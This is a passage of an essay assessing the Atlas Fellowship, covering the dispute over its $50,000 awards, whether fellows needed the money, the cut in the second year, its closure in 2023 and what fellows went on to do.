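SPARC and ESPR had recruited very able teenagers for years without paying them. The critic therefore doubted that Atlas needed to offer $50,000, suggested that $25,000 would have attracted most of the same people, and suspected that even $5,000 with no conditions would have done as well.

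Defenders replied that a few people account for most of the good a group does. One reader argued that it could be worth spending an extra $45,000 to attract one student in the 99th percentile of potential impact instead of ten in the 95th. The reader also thought rich fellows strengthened the case for a big award, since a student who doesn't need money takes more persuading.

This defence works only if Atlas can tell teenagers at the 99th percentile from those at the 95th using a few hours of puzzles and an interview, and if the extra money changes who applies. A student from a wealthy family may care less about the money than about meeting the other students, which SPARC already offered. Neither side had data on this, as another reader, who preferred an award of $10,000 to $30,000, admitted.

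In its second year, Atlas cut the award by four-fifths and still filled a cohort of about the same size. This is some evidence for the critic's view, but it isn't decisive, because by then Atlas had a year's reputation and gave applicants more notice than the 19 days they had in the first year. Nobody outside Atlas can compare the quality of the two cohorts.

### Did the fellows need it?

Friends of the critic said that many fellows' parents could already pay for college. The critic also took "talent search" to mean looking for poor or overlooked students, and asked for fellows' countries and family backgrounds. Two readers understood the phrase to mean finding able people anywhere, though one looked it up and found that the critic's sense was also common.

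A fellow responded by citing a poll Vollmer had run on who would benefit from a scholarship covering the full cost of college. Of the 50 to 60 fellows who replied, seven said their parents were paying for everything and nine already had such a scholarship. Another 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or let them borrow less, and 23 said they could attend a better college if money were no concern. The fellow who cited the poll had a place at Cambridge but might have to turn it down. Even with Atlas's money, this fellow expected to owe about $150,000 after a degree at a top university.

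The critic objected that the wording gave fellows a reason to say they would benefit from a full scholarship if they thought there was even a small chance that Atlas would pay for one. The fellow conceded that people who couldn't afford college were more likely to answer, but doubted that many had lied. From conversations, the fellow counted 12 fellows who could not easily afford college and five who could.

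The poll is decent evidence that most of the fellows who replied were not from rich families, but only about half the cohort replied. It is poor evidence of how many fellows were in real need, because a student from a comfortable family could truthfully say that a free degree would help. A finalist suggested paying $20,000 to students from most of the world and $10,000 to those from countries such as the United States and Britain. Atlas had done the reverse in India, where its awards were about a quarter of the usual size.

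Some defenders thought college fees were irrelevant. One reader recalled writing dull corporate software and teaching maths to cover living costs during early research, and wished for that time back. Having rich parents doesn't help if they won't pay those costs. A fellow whose family could afford college said the scholarship had made it possible to consider a year abroad, perhaps unpaid, at a company the fellow believed in.

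This is the best case for giving money to students who can already afford tuition. Two replies weakened it. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, already paid people's living costs while they started in research, although it was slow to decide and wanted a specific plan, which beginners often lack. Another reader asked why a scholarship meant to give students freedom should be limited to academic expenses. One fellow said that most of them had spent hardly any of the money by February. Some had spent a few thousand dollars, and others had paid for a first semester of college.

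### Could anyone judge it yet?

Several readers thought the critic was asking too early. One said experienced founders and funders were entitled to test the idea that scholarships for teenagers might produce $500 million of benefit, and that a few years would show whether they were right.

The junior counsellor assumed that about 60 of the fellows planned to study computer science, mathematics or a related subject. The world had fewer than 500 full-time researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. If Atlas led five fellows to become alignment researchers when they would otherwise have done other work, it would have enlarged the field by 1 per cent, at a cost of $2 million per researcher. The counsellor did not guess how many fellows would make this change, but believed that the cohort would eventually save more than 2,000 lives, about as many as $10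 million spent on bed nets would save. The counsellor admitted that there was no hard evidence for this.

Vollmer declined to answer the critique. He wrote that it had done too much collateral damage by leaking documents, accusing a student and exposing former staff, and that he didn't want to encourage such posts, though he welcomed thoughtful criticism. He had good reason to object to those parts, but the questions about the size of the award were fair. One reader pointed out that the reasoning behind the $50,000 must exist somewhere and would take little effort to post.

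The critic had also asked about a possible conflict of interest in the first grant. Open Philanthropy's communications officer replied that the grant's investigator had followed its policy on disclosing relationships, and that its decision-makers had reviewed the disclosure and approved the investigator to continue. Atlas had also bought a coffee table for about $2,200, though the critic repeated a rumour that it cost $10,000. Vollmer thought the table excessive, so the organisation behind LessWrong had since bought it from Atlas at the listed price.

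### The second year and the closure

The cut from $50,000 to $10,000 saved $4 million for every 100 fellows. Atlas also planned for at most 100 finalists instead of 500, which saved up to $400,000 more. It added eight-week online projects that fellows set up and ran themselves, such as modelling infectious diseases with a professor's guidance or studying deep learning with a tutor.

By the time these savings took effect, Vollmer was losing confidence in the programme. In the closing letter of November 2023 on the Atlas Fellowship's website, he gave three reasons for stopping. He had wanted to teach hundreds of students a year, but funders were now unlikely to pay for that. Atlas had helped exceptional young people start ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. He and other staff also thought that, because AI was advancing fast, they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

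FTX's collapse explains much of the change in funding, but Atlas could have carried on at its existing size if its leaders had thought the results justified it. Vollmer's admission that the programme had fallen short of his hopes is therefore the most telling of the three, especially as he had little to gain from saying this to fellows and their parents. He wrote that the team had evaluated its effects thoroughly, but Atlas does not seem to have published the evaluation.

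His view of AI also undermined the case for the original plan. Training teenagers is a good investment if the problem will still be open in the 2030s. Someone who expects the critical years to come sooner should prefer to work on the problem now or recruit adults who can.

The charity continued to operate after the programme ended. Its expenses fell 81 per cent in 2024, to $827,000, according to Grantable. At the end of that year it held $2.18 million and owed $1.64 million, almost all of it in unpaid grants, according to Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*. These grants were probably scholarships, since Atlas had let fellows leave money with it until after they graduated.

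### What the fellows did next

After the closure, Vollmer set up a public test of Atlas's results on Manifold with the question *Will ≥20 Atlas Fellows be actively working on ambitious projects*. There were roughly 230 fellows across both years, so a "yes" required about 9 per cent of them. On 1 October 2024, each had to be putting significant time into a project that was aimed at a large-scale problem and showed visible recent progress. Finished or abandoned projects would not count.

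Vollmer would judge this himself. He wanted research at least as good as an above-average MIT undergraduate's, with ideas that might advance a field. The subject could be anything from hepatitis E vaccines to private mercenary companies. A business could count too, and its founder did not have to share effective altruists' goals or give away the profits.

His examples of work that met the standard included Airbound, a start-up that makes delivery drones, and two studies in interpretability, which is research into how AI models work internally. One traced how a small version of the language model GPT-2 works out that "Mary" should follow text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The other changed what a larger version of GPT-2 wrote by adding numbers to its internal calculations while it ran, without retraining it. Each study had several authors, so it is hard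 to say how much of the work a fellow did.

Vollmer also listed projects that he found exciting but that fell just short, such as bringing Burkina Faso's first team to the International Mathematical Olympiad and taking a course in technical AI safety. Studying hard subjects at college to apply them to global problems did not count either, though most fellows were of college age.

When a reader asked, Vollmer guessed that two to seven fellows met the standard at the time, but said he had not tried hard to count. It is unclear how he finally resolved the question, and nobody seems to have published a fuller tally of fellows' work in 2025 or 2026. Open Philanthropy's $8.8 million alone works out to about $1.3 million per active project if there were seven, or $4.4 million if there were two. This calculation may be too harsh on Atlas, since people in their late teens have had little time to finish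 anything, and one outstanding career could still change the result.

Ambition is also an imperfect measure of what the funders wanted. One 2022 fellow told the organisers that Atlas's teaching on advanced AI had inspired work on a proposal for an international agency to verify how countries use AI. The proposal became part of a report for the UN's disaster risk office. That is close to Open Philanthropy's aim of reducing catastrophic risks. But in September 2024, traders on another forecasting question put the chance that an Atlas fellow would launch an AGI startup worth more than $1 million by 2030 at 92 per cent. A million dollars is a low valuation for an AI company, but a fellow who founded an AGI startup might add to the danger that Open Philanthropy was paying to reduce.

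None of these projects shows what Atlas changed, because exceptional students often do well without help. The study of Mary and John appeared in October 2022, about two months after the last Berkeley session, and anyone who helped with such research so soon was probably already well on the way to an AI career.

The finalists were a natural comparison group. If Atlas had followed the weakest fellows and the strongest finalists for several years, the difference in their outcomes would have been a fair estimate of what the fellowship added. With only a handful of successes in the whole programme, though, a difference of two or three successes could easily have been luck.

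### The argument returns

Atlas came up again in December 2025, when people in effective altruism expected large donations from employees of the AI company Anthropic. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that FTX's collapse had cut short the movement's discussion of how sudden wealth affects a community that relies on trust. It quoted CitizenTen's warning from April 2022, including the passage about Atlas's $50,000.

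The quotation also repeated the phrase "no strings attached", which readers had disputed at the time, and the post did not correct it. The post also added no evidence that people had cheated to get into Atlas. The example shows how generous funders had become by 2022, but not that their generosity attracted frauds.

Some replies questioned whether the money would arrive. One reader gave rough odds of 50 per cent to each of three things: that Anthropic would sell shares to the public within two years, that its newly rich would give heavily to the movement's own institutions, and that worrying in advance would help. The reader put the combined chance that the conversation was worth having yet at about 10 per cent, but said the numbers were only illustrative. Another commenter estimated that Anthropic's staff held $21 billion in shares and expected giving on the scale of ten new Open Philanthropies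 within two to six years. The sceptic answered that if people sympathetic to effective altruism owned half the shares and gave away half of that, the total would be about $5 billion, or roughly one Open Philanthropy.

Others accepted that money was coming, but their fears differed from CitizenTen's. One worried less about a student faking an interest to get a free trip than about organisations that would stop criticising AI companies to avoid losing donors who owned shares in them. Atlas is a poor guide to that danger because it comes from the donors' interests, not the size of the awards.

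CitizenTen had asked in 2022 for a remedy for insincere applicants, and one reader proposed one. Anyone seeking money to work on a problem would first have to show that they had done something about it that others had not, such as careful research or a useful side project. This is harder to fake than enthusiasm, and Atlas already gave some weight to independent projects when it chose fellows. But a strict rule would have shut out teenagers who had to spend their free time earning money.
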